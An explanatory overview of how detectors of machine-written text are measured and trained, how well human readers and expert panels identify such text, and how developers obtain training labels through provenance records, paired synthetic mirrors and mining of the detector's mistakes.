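# Training detectors of machine-written text when human judges are weaker than the detector

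## What does a detector of machine-written text learn from?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the results now read much like human writing. A detector of machine-written text is a program meant to tell the two apart. It gives a passage a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is near 0 if the passage resembles human writing and near 1 if it resembles a language model's output. The model that wrote a machine-written text is called its generator. Teachers run student essays through detectors, and the commercial detector Pangram has integrations with Gmail and the newsletter service Substack, according to *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026).

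To turn the score into a verdict, the user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and flags every text that scores above it. The score is easy to misread because it need not be the probability that a machine wrote the text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". That number might be a rescaled output of the model, the fraction of sentences that look machine-written, or a rank within some reference collection.

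### Measuring a detector

Take ten texts of known origin, with the scores that an imaginary detector gave them.

| Origin | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 |
| Machine-written | 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one of the five human texts, the one that scored 0.70. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts it flags, is therefore 20%. It catches four of the five machine texts, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 80%. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never raise it, so detectors with different thresholds are hard to compare.

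AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human text. The table contains 25 pairs of one machine text and one human text. Two pairs are in the wrong order, because the machine texts at 0.40 and 0.65 both score below the human text at 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

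TPR at 1% FPR uses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of human texts. With only five human texts, the detector can't flag any of them, so the threshold is 0.70, the highest human score. The detector flags only texts that score above it, which catches three of the five machine texts, or 60%. (A real measurement needs at least a hundred human texts for the 1% limit to be meaningful.) One person who happens to write like a machine can lower this measure much more than AUROC. If the human text at 0.70 scored 0.95 instead, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.84, while TPR at 1% FPR would fall from 60% to 20%.

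Researchers care about the stricter measure because a false flag is often an accusation. The rarity of machine-written text also matters. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector that catches 95% of those with an FPR of 5%. It flags 95 machine-written essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being machine-written. If half the essays were machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Cutting the FPR to 1% in the first case leaves 99 false flags, so about half of the flags are correct.

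Thresholds also transfer poorly from one kind of text to another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text but measured higher rates on web pages. On familiar kinds of text, though, the best detectors now easily stay below 1%. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents written by people, and it flagged none as machine-written. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts in their collection.

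### One training step

Pangram and most other detectors in use are neural networks trained on labelled examples. The developer collects texts and labels each one 0 for human or 1 for machine. These are hard labels; a soft label can take any value between 0 and 1. Most labels come from a record of how the text was produced, rather than from a person's judgment after reading it.

Suppose the next text is a restaurant review that a language model wrote, so its label y is 1. The network converts the words into numbers, passes them through its layers and produces a score p of 0.60. The training program then measures how far the score is from the label. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, give as the standard rule for this task. For a single text it is

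L = −[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

With y = 1, the second term is zero and the loss is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. A score of 0.95 would have given a loss of 0.05, and a score of 0.05 a loss of 3.00. The program then calculates, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights), whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the network scored the same review again, the score might be 0.62. Training repeats this over many thousands or millions of texts, usually in batches. Nobody specifies which features of the writing matter, so the network learns whatever regularities go along with the labels.

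The size of the nudge depends on the gap between score and label. That gap is 0.40 for the review above and 0.001 for a machine text that already scores 0.999, so the detector learns almost nothing from easy texts. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) report that training stalled before the network had gone through the data once, and they suspect that most examples were trivially easy. To fix this, they ran the half-trained detector over a large pool of human documents, picked out the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-written, had language models write counterparts on the same content, and trained on those.

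If a person wrote the text and the detector correctly scores it 0.05, but somebody has labelled it 1, the same arithmetic gives a loss of 3.00 and a gap of 0.95. The update then moves the detector strongly toward the wrong answer, because the formula uses only the label, regardless of who wrote the text. The more confident the detector was in the right answer, the more strongly the update moves it away. A search for texts that the detector "gets wrong" will also find mislabelled ones, which is one reason to choose the pool of texts carefully. Emi and Spero used only datasets from 2021 or earlier, to keep machine-written text from being labelled as human.

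### Detectors that hardly need labels

An older kind of detector needs no training step. Its builder picks a statistic that tends to differ between human and machine text, computes it with an existing language model, and sets a threshold. The simplest choice is the average log-probability of the tokens. For example, if a language model assigns the words in a four-word phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the average of their natural logarithms is −0.83. A phrase with two unexpected words, at 0.5, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.1, averages −1.85. Generators favour likely words, so a high average suggests machine text. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, and is high when the model assigns the text low probability. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey, describes an early version that used the language model GPT-2 and flagged a text if its likelihood was closer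 to the mean for machine texts than to the mean for human ones.

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a more sophisticated statistic, based on the idea that text from a generator sits near a local peak of that generator's probability function, so small rewrites should make it less likely. A second model produces up to 100 versions of the passage by replacing short spans, and the detector subtracts their average log-probability from that of the original. A large drop suggests that a machine wrote the passage. On news articles from five generators, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for plain log-probability. The main experiments assumed access to the generator's own probabilities, which someone checking a stranger's essay rarely has.

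Labels play a small part in these methods. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, notes that they typically still use labelled data for calibration, but this means setting a threshold rather than fitting millions of weights. Human texts alone are enough to set a threshold for a fixed false positive rate. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) set thresholds for Kazakh at a 1% false positive rate on one set of human passages. The rate on unseen human passages stayed between 0.6% and 1.4%, but the detectors missed much of the machine text.

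The weakness is that the statistic is fixed in advance, and some human writing scores like machine text on it. People writing in a second language, for example, also tend to use predictable words. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Liang's team traced much of this to low perplexity. When they had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

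A trained detector can find features that nobody thought to compute, and it usually outperforms a detector that uses a chosen statistic. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds on single sentences from four generators. At a 1% false positive rate, the best statistic caught about 3% of machine sentences on average, while RADAR, a trained detector, caught 28%. Trained detectors don't always have such an advantage. On whole paragraphs from an essay dataset, a statistic based on token ranks caught 61%, compared with 70% for RADAR and 41% for another trained detector.

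But a trained detector depends on its examples and can fail on text unlike them. Ren and colleagues tested a version of Pangram earlier than 4.1 on text from GPT 5.4 after that model's release. It recognised only 34% of the outputs as even partly machine-written, though it was nearly perfect on older models. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports that one detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages. Its AUROC was 0.292, well below chance, which means it tended to rate human text as more likely to be machine-written than machine text. Labels therefore matter a great deal for trained detectors and rather little for statistical ones, so the question of who is fit to supply them mostly concerns trained detectors.

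### Which system outperforms people

A generator may produce text that readers cannot recognise as machine-written, and a detector may still recognise it. Ren and colleagues trained a small network, in about twenty minutes on a single graphics processor, to separate human scientific abstracts from machine rewrites. When the training data matched the test data, the network was almost perfect, even on single sentences. This surprised them, because people find the task hard by inspection. The traces of machine writing are in the text whether or not a reader can pick them out. Every detector would be reduced to guessing only if a generator's output had exactly the same distribution as human writing.

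A detector can outperform human readers and still be unreliable. The same team optimised a rewriting prompt against Pangram and cut Pangram's detection rate from 96.0% to 27.0%.

Most research on weak supervisors concerns people who rate a language model's answers and may one day be unable to judge them. In detector training, the supervised system is the detector, and the generator only supplies some of the texts. The supervisor is whatever provides the training signal, such as a person, a record of how the text was produced, or another model. Wu and colleagues argue that a human supervisor may well be weaker than the detector. They compare near-chance human accuracy on GPT-3 text with RADAR's 87.3% accuracy on essays. Because these figures come from different texts, the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

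### Two responses to a weak supervisor

Ordinary supervised learning relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model, as Ansh writes in a post on the forum LessWrong. When the labeller is not more capable, one can try to strengthen the supervisor, an approach called scalable oversight. Its methods include having models criticise each other's answers and breaking a hard problem into parts that a person can judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) write in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that these methods typically exploit special structure in the task, such as an answer being easier to check than to produce. For detection, an example of strengthening the supervisor is GLTR, a tool that shows a reader how probable each word of a passage is according to a language model. But a bare score of 0.97 has no steps to check, so a reader who wants to verify it has to do the detection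 again, which removes some of the advantage that scalable oversight usually relies on.

The other response keeps the weak supervisor and tries to get more out of its labels. Burns and colleagues observed that a strong language model can become more accurate than the weak supervisor whose labels it trained on, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They recognized that the strong model might instead copy the supervisor's errors, since the loss rewards doing so. But it might already represent the relevant distinction from its earlier training on large amounts of text, in which case flawed labels could be enough to draw it out. To try this with a detector, one would train it on readers' guesses and test it against the texts' true origins. The result would depend on whether the network already represents some of the differences between human and machine writing, and on whether readers'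 mistakes are scattered or follow a pattern that is easy to learn.

The two approaches can be combined, and Ansh thinks researchers should treat them as one line of work. For example, a rater could see a model's critique before judging, and training could then use only the judgements the rater felt confident about. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods of both kinds still require labels or final verdicts from the weak supervisor, which it may not be able to provide.

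When a detector is more accurate than its human judges, training on their labels may hold it back, and their agreement may be a poor measure of its accuracy. Suppose a reader is right about 60% of texts and a detector about 95%, with independent errors. They disagree on 41% of texts, and the detector is right in about 93% of those cases. Training it on the reader's labels would push it toward the wrong answer in most of them. If it were graded by how often it agreed with the reader, a perfect detector would score 60%, while one that copied all of the reader's mistakes would score 100%.

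## Can people tell machine-written text from human writing?

Most people do little better than chance at telling machine-written text from human writing. Measured accuracy ranges from about 50% to above 99%, and much of the variation depends on who the readers are. Whether detectors outperform people therefore depends on which people and which detector are compared.

### Untrained readers

The near-chance figure for human readers that Wu and colleagues rely on comes from *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), a study from the early days of fluent generators. The team hired 780 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them five passages from stories, local news articles or recipes. Each passage ended at a sentence break soon after 100 words. People had written some of the passages, and GPT-3 or its predecessor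 GPT-2 had generated the rest. The workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

Workers who saw GPT-2 text identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time. Those who saw GPT-3 text were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 trials, workers answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although half the texts were machine-written. The share of "definitely" answers was hardly different for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, so workers apparently didn't notice that the task was harder.

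Clark's team then read a sample of 150 explanations. Nearly half of the reasons were about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and a quarter were about what the passage said. Readers cited the same features to support opposite verdicts. Some took a spelling mistake as proof of a human author, while others believed that machines have terrible grammar. Agreement between readers, corrected for chance, was close to zero.

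Some training helped a little. The team recruited another 1,170 workers for the GPT-3 task and gave them one of three short preparations. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after practice on matched pairs of human and machine text, and 55% after three practice passages with the answer and an explanation following each guess. Only the 55% was a statistically significant improvement, and even that disappeared when the team looked at stories, news or recipes alone. Three passages are very little practice, so the result doesn't rule out people learning the task over weeks or months.

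Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, turned to the short descriptions people write of themselves on job, dating and home-rental sites. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read real profiles and ones from language models. In the three main experiments they identified the source 50% to 52% of the time. Paying participants for correct answers left them at 51.6%, and telling them after each guess whether they were right left them at 51.2%. (The other three experiments tested something else, described below.)

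The participants agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing at random (kappa was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since the participants' accuracy was still at chance, Jakesch and colleagues concluded that they shared some wrong ideas about machine writing. To identify these ideas, the team measured which features of a profile were associated with participants judging it machine-written, and which were associated with it actually being machine-written. The percentages below are changes in the odds.

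| Feature of the profile | Effect on readers' verdicts | Relation to the true source |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to be called machine | 23% more likely to be machine |
| Repetition | 8% more likely to be called machine | 47% more likely to be machine |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely to be called machine | 15% less likely to be machine |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More likely to be called machine | More often human |
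| First person, family topics | More likely to be called human | No clear relation |

Readers gave too little weight to the two useful cues and let the others cancel them out. The team showed this by asking a separate group of workers only whether a profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A rule that called a profile machine-written if at least one in three of these workers found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, more often than the readers who judged authorship directly.

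Readers tend to make the same mistakes, so their verdicts are predictable. In the remaining three experiments, the team trained classifiers on readers' verdicts and used them to select machine-written profiles that looked human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. A detector trained on the same verdicts could learn the same preference for these machine-written profiles.

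Outside the laboratory, readers who call a text "AI-generated" may not be making a claim about its origin. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found suspicions of machine authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used the phrase to complain about shallow or formulaic writing. Nobody knows the true origin of most of these books, so the reviews can't be used to measure how accurate the suspicions were. A collection of such remarks would partly be a record of what readers disliked.

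*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned readers to get immediate feedback after each text or no feedback until the end. Readers who got immediate feedback learned to tell the two kinds of text apart. The others made the most errors when they felt most confident, a problem that immediate feedback largely removed. This seems to contradict Jakesch's 51.2%. This may be because Jakesch's profiles were short and the useful cues in them weak, so readers would have needed many more examples to learn which cues worked.

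### Newer generators and professional readers

Since those first experiments, the generators have improved, and readers have had years to get used to them. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded that people cannot tell machine-written news fragments from human ones. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The machine fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models. The average slider position was near the middle for every generator, and the difference between human and machine fragments was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

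Loth and colleagues' data suggest only that people who read almost nothing but machine-written news didn't recognise it as such. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the judgements were spread evenly, only about 46 concerned human writing, and the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The published statistics are also hard to reconcile, because the comparison between the six generators implies 2,355 judgements of machine text, more than the study's total. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30. The researchers attribute the fall to fatigue, which would also affect readers hired to label thousands of texts.

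*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to recognise machine-made text, images or voices. Seventeen reported no confidence that people could beat chance. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. In one, 576 Hungarian readers recognised the author of a narrative 66% of the time. In the other, people chatting with an unknown partner were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they didn't.

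"Two of 24" understates what some readers can do, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, however many texts each of them judged. Goodman and colleagues, for example, had two people rate personal statements from applicants to a physical therapy programme, and the raters were 97% and 99% accurate in identifying the machine-written ones. But with a sample size of two, even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 34%, so it doesn't count as clearly better than chance. The same applied to two expert poets who both recognised a machine-written poem. Two people are, however, a poor sample for judging what readers in general can do. Ramos searched one database, read the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, and did not pool the results because the studies differed too much.

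The studies in the review give stronger evidence that knowledge of a subject doesn't usually help. Admissions readers at a medical school correctly identified the authorship of personal statements 56% of the time. Experienced oral surgeons were right about full-length manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time, and clinical psychologists couldn't tell machine-written advice from advice written by colleagues. *Confidence without consensus?* reports a similar failure among reviewers of urology abstracts. Most of the difficulty came from abstracts written by Claude, which the reviewers judged to be human almost as often as human-written ones. Reviewers' confidence didn't indicate whether they were right.

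Some accuracy figures look better or worse than they are because of the answer options readers had. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* reports an overall human accuracy of 19%, but readers could also answer that a text mixed human and machine writing, so 50% isn't the right benchmark. The result is still bad. Readers correctly identified only five of the 30 texts written by people alone, calling 12 mixtures and 13 machine-written.

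Accuracy measured only on human text, or only on machine text, can mislead too. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) had native speakers with expertise in the task judge about 9,000 texts in nine languages. They averaged 87.6%, far above the usual results, but did much worse on tweets in Arabic dialects. For Gulf Arabic, they recognised 81.3% of human tweets but only 28.7% of machine tweets, because they mostly answered "human" for both. The average of the two figures is 55%, and guessing would give 50%. For the other three dialects, the average was between 52% and 54%.

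In Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between two opinion pieces, each time choosing the one they thought a human had written. Both groups of writers had used the same chatbot, and most submissions were nearly word for word what it had produced. The only difference between the groups was that one had been warned about detection software, and judges chose that group's pieces 54.13% of the time. Because there was no correct answer, this figure doesn't measure detection accuracy, although it resembles the other figures.

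### People who write with language models

The strongest evidence against the general pessimism about human detection comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired five native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to judge 60 articles. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and did about as well as chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background to the fifth, and all four did well on the same articles. They call these four and the original daily editor experts, although none had been trained in detection or told which of their answers were wrong.

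Half of the 60 articles came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o wrote the other half, matching each human article's title, subtitle and approximate length so that judges couldn't use the topic to tell them apart. The non-experts flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, while the experts flagged 93% and 3%. Both groups were confident, with the non-experts at 4.0 and the experts at 4.4 on a five-point scale, so self-reported confidence would have been a poor way to find the experts.

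Four more batches of 60 articles followed, with machine articles from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experts was wrong only once, on an o1-pro article that they labeled human-written. The selection of the experts can't explain this accuracy, because although the team chose the first expert partly for a high score on the first batch, the other 240 articles were new to all five.

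The experts used some of the same features as ordinary readers, but more precisely. Non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of a machine, while experts looked for the particular words that generators overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, and sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three items, in 36%. Non-experts expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the experts correctly expected human writers to make more mistakes, as Jakesch's team had found in the profiles. Experts also noticed quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One expert paid attention to invented names, with good reason, since 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah.

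Such knowledge can go out of date, and it varied between the experts. In two of the five batches, the team had disguised the machine articles. The expert vote was right about every article in both, but in the harder one, one expert caught none of the 30 machine articles and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones. The expert who caught none had caught 93% of the disguised GPT-4o articles, then only 17% of the first o1-pro articles, which were undisguised. Russell and colleagues traced this to a reliance on informality, because this expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and o1-pro used both. Words like "delve" caused the opposite mistake when a human journalist used them.

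The study covers short, professionally edited non-fiction in American English, and five experts are too few to show what everyone with similar habits could do. But it shows that people can perceive clues that ordinary readers miss. The experts, who worked with machine text every day, had learned to spot these clues without being taught.

### What a majority vote adds

The average expert in Russell's study was right about 91% of the time, while the vote was right in 299 cases out of 300. Probability theory explains most of the difference. Suppose that five people judge a text independently and that each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

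p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that all five are right, the second that exactly four are, and the third that exactly three are. For p = 0.9 the terms are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, so the majority is right 99% of the time. For p = 0.55 they are 0.050, 0.206 and 0.337, and the majority is right 59% of the time. Voting helps good judges much more than poor ones. Roughly 160 independent readers at 55% would be needed for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

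This assumes that the judges make their mistakes on different texts. Suppose instead that 5% of texts fool all five of the 90% judges, perhaps because a person wrote them in a style that everyone associates with machines. On the remaining texts each judge errs independently about 5% of the time, so each is still 90% accurate overall. The vote removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so it is right 95% of the time, and adding a hundred more judges of the same kind wouldn't improve it.

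Voting can even lower accuracy. Jakesch's participants called 65.7% of the specially selected machine profiles human, so they were right about only 34.3%. At that rate, the formula gives a majority of five about a 22% chance of being right. When most people hold the same mistaken belief, a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer. The readers in Clark's GPT-3 trials barely agreed with one another and were right half the time, so a vote would not have helped.

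Russell's experts come close to the favourable case. If their errors were independent, then given each expert's accuracy, the vote should have been wrong about 1.5 times in 300, and it was wrong once. One error is weak evidence of independence, but independence is plausible because the experts attended to different things. Two emphasised grammar and lists of three, one looked at how the article flowed, one at the quotations and one at the names. When o1-pro's informal style misled one of them, the others were mostly relying on other features. Training a panel from a common checklist might make its members more accurate, but a mistake in the checklist could make their errors less independent.

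### Are detectors superhuman?

Wu and colleagues write that current detectors "are even smarter than humans". The two figures behind this claim, 49.9% for Clark's readers and 87.3% for RADAR, come from different texts and conditions. Clark's passages were little more than 100 words long, and Wu and colleagues themselves argue that longer texts are easier to detect. The readers were crowd workers who earned $1.25 for five passages and had no practice, while RADAR had been trained for the task.

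A fair comparison of people and detectors gives both the same texts. Russell and colleagues ran several detectors, including RADAR, on the articles their annotators had read. Each batch contained equal numbers of human-written and machine-written articles, so readers can calculate accuracy from the published rates.

| Judge | Accuracy on the first batch (GPT-4o, no disguise) | Accuracy on all 300 articles |
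|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, average of four | 52% | Not tested |
| RADAR | 83% | 57% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 83% |
| Experts, average of five | 95% | 91% |
| Pangram | 100% | 98% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 100% | 99.7% |

On the first batch, RADAR's accuracy was 83%, which was clearly better than the non-experts', worse than the experts' and close to the 87.3% that Wu and colleagues quote. Over all five batches its accuracy fell to 57%, because it caught only 15% of the machine articles and none of those from Claude or o1-pro. A strict threshold may partly explain this, since RADAR flagged just 2% of the human articles and a lower threshold would probably have caught more machine text. Binoculars, an open detector based on perplexity, made no errors on the first batch but did worse than the average expert overall. Only the commercial detector Pangram did about as well as the expert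 vote. Its standard version was wrong about six articles and a version built for disguised text was wrong about five, compared with one for the vote. A sample of 300 articles is too small to rank Pangram and the expert vote on that difference.

In other comparisons on the same or similar material, detectors mostly beat human readers, but those readers were not experts in Russell's sense. *M4* (2023), a collection of machine-written text in several languages, reports that annotators judged Reddit posts with 77% accuracy and scientific abstracts with 72%. A detector was nearly perfect on both and beat every annotator. The developers had trained it on the same kinds of text, while some of the annotators were non-native English speakers who didn't know ChatGPT's habits. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a web survey in Japan by Zaitsu and colleagues, whose participants correctly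 identified only 31.5% of human texts. A statistical analysis of writing style reached 99.8% on the same material. The survey figure covers only human texts, so readers who tended to suspect that a text was machine-written would score badly even if they caught most of the machine text.

Detectors don't always outperform people, even those without special experience. In a study from Ramos's review, Fiedler and Döpke gave excerpts in the style of German theses to 63 university lecturers and to detectors. Both recognised the machine text only slightly more often than chance. The lecturers correctly identified 57% of the machine excerpts and 64% of the human ones.

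The claim of superhuman detection therefore holds when the best detectors are compared with ordinary readers, whom they beat by a wide margin. RADAR, the detector in Wu's example, beats ordinary readers on some text but was close to chance on most of the text Russell's team gave it. The best detector of early 2025 performed about as well as a panel of experienced readers.

It is unknown whether that is still true, because there doesn't seem to be a comparable test of experts on the generators of 2026. Detectors have been tested more recently. Desai and colleagues, who include a Pangram employee, checked detectors on 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. That comparison was with language models, so it doesn't show how Russell's experts would have done. They might have kept up by using the new generators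 every day. But one of the five lost most of their ability when a single new model arrived, and only three members need to make the same mistake for the panel to be wrong.

Even if a human panel were accurate enough to supervise a detector, its labels would be expensive. Russell's annotators earned $2 per article, so a majority vote of five cost $10. At that price, a million labels would cost $10 million.

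## If people cannot tell, where do training labels come from?

Developers of detectors rarely pay people to label text as human-written or machine-written. They can have a language model write the machine half of their training data, so they already know its origin. Labels based on a record of a text's origin are called provenance labels.

### Labels from the record

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used a simple version of the usual procedure. They took 5,000 human texts from each of three sources (news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia) and had 13 language models, ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each continue the first 20 tokens of every text. They cut all texts to about 120 tokens and labeled the human originals 0 and the continuations 1. They then trained one detector per model on equal numbers of both. On new texts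 from the model they were trained on, the detectors averaged about 94% accuracy for news, 96% for reviews and 95% for Wikipedia.

Nobody had to recognise machine writing to assign these labels. The label 1 means only that the text came from the generator, which the developer knows because the developer's own program requested it. The label would be correct even if no reader could tell the continuation from the original. Labelling this way is also cheap. The GPT-4 texts cost the team about $450, which would have paid for about 225 human judgements at the $2 per article that Russell's annotators earned.

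Provenance labels remain correct however poorly people can tell human from machine text. Wu and colleagues argue that labels in this field are widely unreliable, partly because detection "surpasses human cognition", but that reason applies only to labels people assign by reading the texts. Their better reason is that people and language models often write a text together. Even then, labelling may not require a reader. For their own experiments on mixed text, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the machine text with human text, so they already knew the proportions.

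Some texts could easily have come from either source, especially short ones. Suppose that the review "Great food, friendly staff" occurs 40 times in the training data, 30 times from people and 10 times from a generator. The detector has to give all 40 copies the same score p, and its total loss on them is

−[ 10 · ln p + 30 · ln(1 − p) ]

This is smallest at p = 10/40, or 0.25. Each of the 40 labels is correct and is either 0 or 1, but training on them together leads the detector to give a score that reflects how uncertain the origin of such a review is. The text carries too little information for the detector to do better, and a more perceptive labeller wouldn't change that.

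Provenance labels, however, cover only the generators the developer had access to. When Pu and colleagues trained a detector on news texts from all their generators, it classified about 88% of the GPT-4 test set correctly. When they left out GPT-3 and GPT-4, accuracy on the same set fell to 43%, worse than guessing. But when they removed the four largest generators and kept their smaller relatives, accuracy on GPT-4 was still 86%. This suggests that a developer needs text from every family of generators more than from every model. Even so, a new model from a familiar family can differ too much from its relatives for a detector to recognize its text, as GPT 5.4 did for Pangram in Ren's test.

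### Paired prompts

Even with correct labels, a detector can learn to separate human and machine texts by incidental differences, such as genre or length. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the machine texts were essays, a detector could get every training example right by recognising essays. The differences in real collections are less obvious. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared the human and machine texts in three benchmarks and found that the machine texts were shorter in all three and had far fewer paragraphs.

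| Benchmark | Average words, human | Average words, machine | Average paragraphs, human | Average paragraphs, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 695 | 575 | 26.4 | 17.9 |
| COLING | 260 | 238 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Ghostbuster | 587 | 476 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

A detector that trains on such data can lower its loss by counting paragraphs, but the count will mislead it on a website where people write in long blocks. Shortcuts like this may be why trained detectors do worse on unfamiliar text. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, writes that the drop suggests the detectors have fitted features of a particular dataset.

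Emi and Spero try to prevent this by pairing every human text with a machine-written one, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a four-star review of a named business, they ask a language model for a four-star review of the same business at about the same length. For a student essay, they first ask the model for a good title for the original, then for an essay of about the same length with that title. In another variant, they give the model the opening sentences of the original and have it continue, which pulls its style toward the human author's and makes the pair harder to separate. With topic, format and length roughly equal, a detector can lower its loss only by learning differences in how the texts are written.

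If essays from a language model begin with "Sure, here is an essay about", the detector will learn to detect that phrase and little else. Emi and Spero therefore adjusted their prompts by hand for each kind of text, told the model to leave out titles and word counts, and filtered the output for remaining giveaways. Human judgement does enter the data at this step. A person who can't recognise a well-written machine essay can still notice that half the essays open with the same sentence.

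Later papers still use the method. *DAMAGE* (2025), which deals with machine text altered to look human, builds its machine examples with the same prompts. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which describes one of Pangram's later detectors, states that the company generates all of its machine text in-house by mirroring. Pangram also crops texts before training, which should make length less useful as a clue.

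Pairing reduces the accidental differences between the human and machine texts, but it can't remove them all. For example, a generator asked for "around 300 words" may write more or fewer. It can also be unclear whether a difference is accidental. Sparse paragraphing might be a real tendency of the generator or a by-product of how somebody stored the files, and the labels don't show which.

Testing a detector on a kind of text left out of its training data can show whether it has learned something general. Emi and Spero removed all email from their training data and tested the detector on emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them and missed about 2% of the machine-written counterparts. After they added Enron email to the training data, it made no mistakes on 1,000 emails they had held back. Most of what the detector had learned from reviews, books and articles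 therefore carried over to email, though training on email still helped.

### Mining the detector's mistakes

Adding more random pairs soon stops helping. Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of text, and even a million examples in total didn't raise it above 98%. They had collected about 28 million human documents, more than half of them reviews, but training on most of them would not have improved the detector further.

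They solved this by repeating the search for wrongly flagged human texts described earlier. They started with a detector trained on 360,000 examples. In each round they added at most 10,000 wrongly flagged documents from most kinds of text, along with a mirror for each, and retrained the detector, continuing until it stopped improving. Without the mirrors, the added texts would all be unusual and labeled 0 (human), and the detector might learn to classify anything similar as human.

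The pool's 2021 cutoff lets the developers treat every flag as a false positive without a reader having to confirm it. On human documents they had kept out of the search, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles alone from 5.34% to 0.05%.

The improvement is large, but the published results are inconsistent in places. Emi and Spero had too little student writing to search for mistakes in it. They write that performance on student essays didn't change, but their results show the false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. For email, they report a rate of 0.8% in one place and 0.00% in another.

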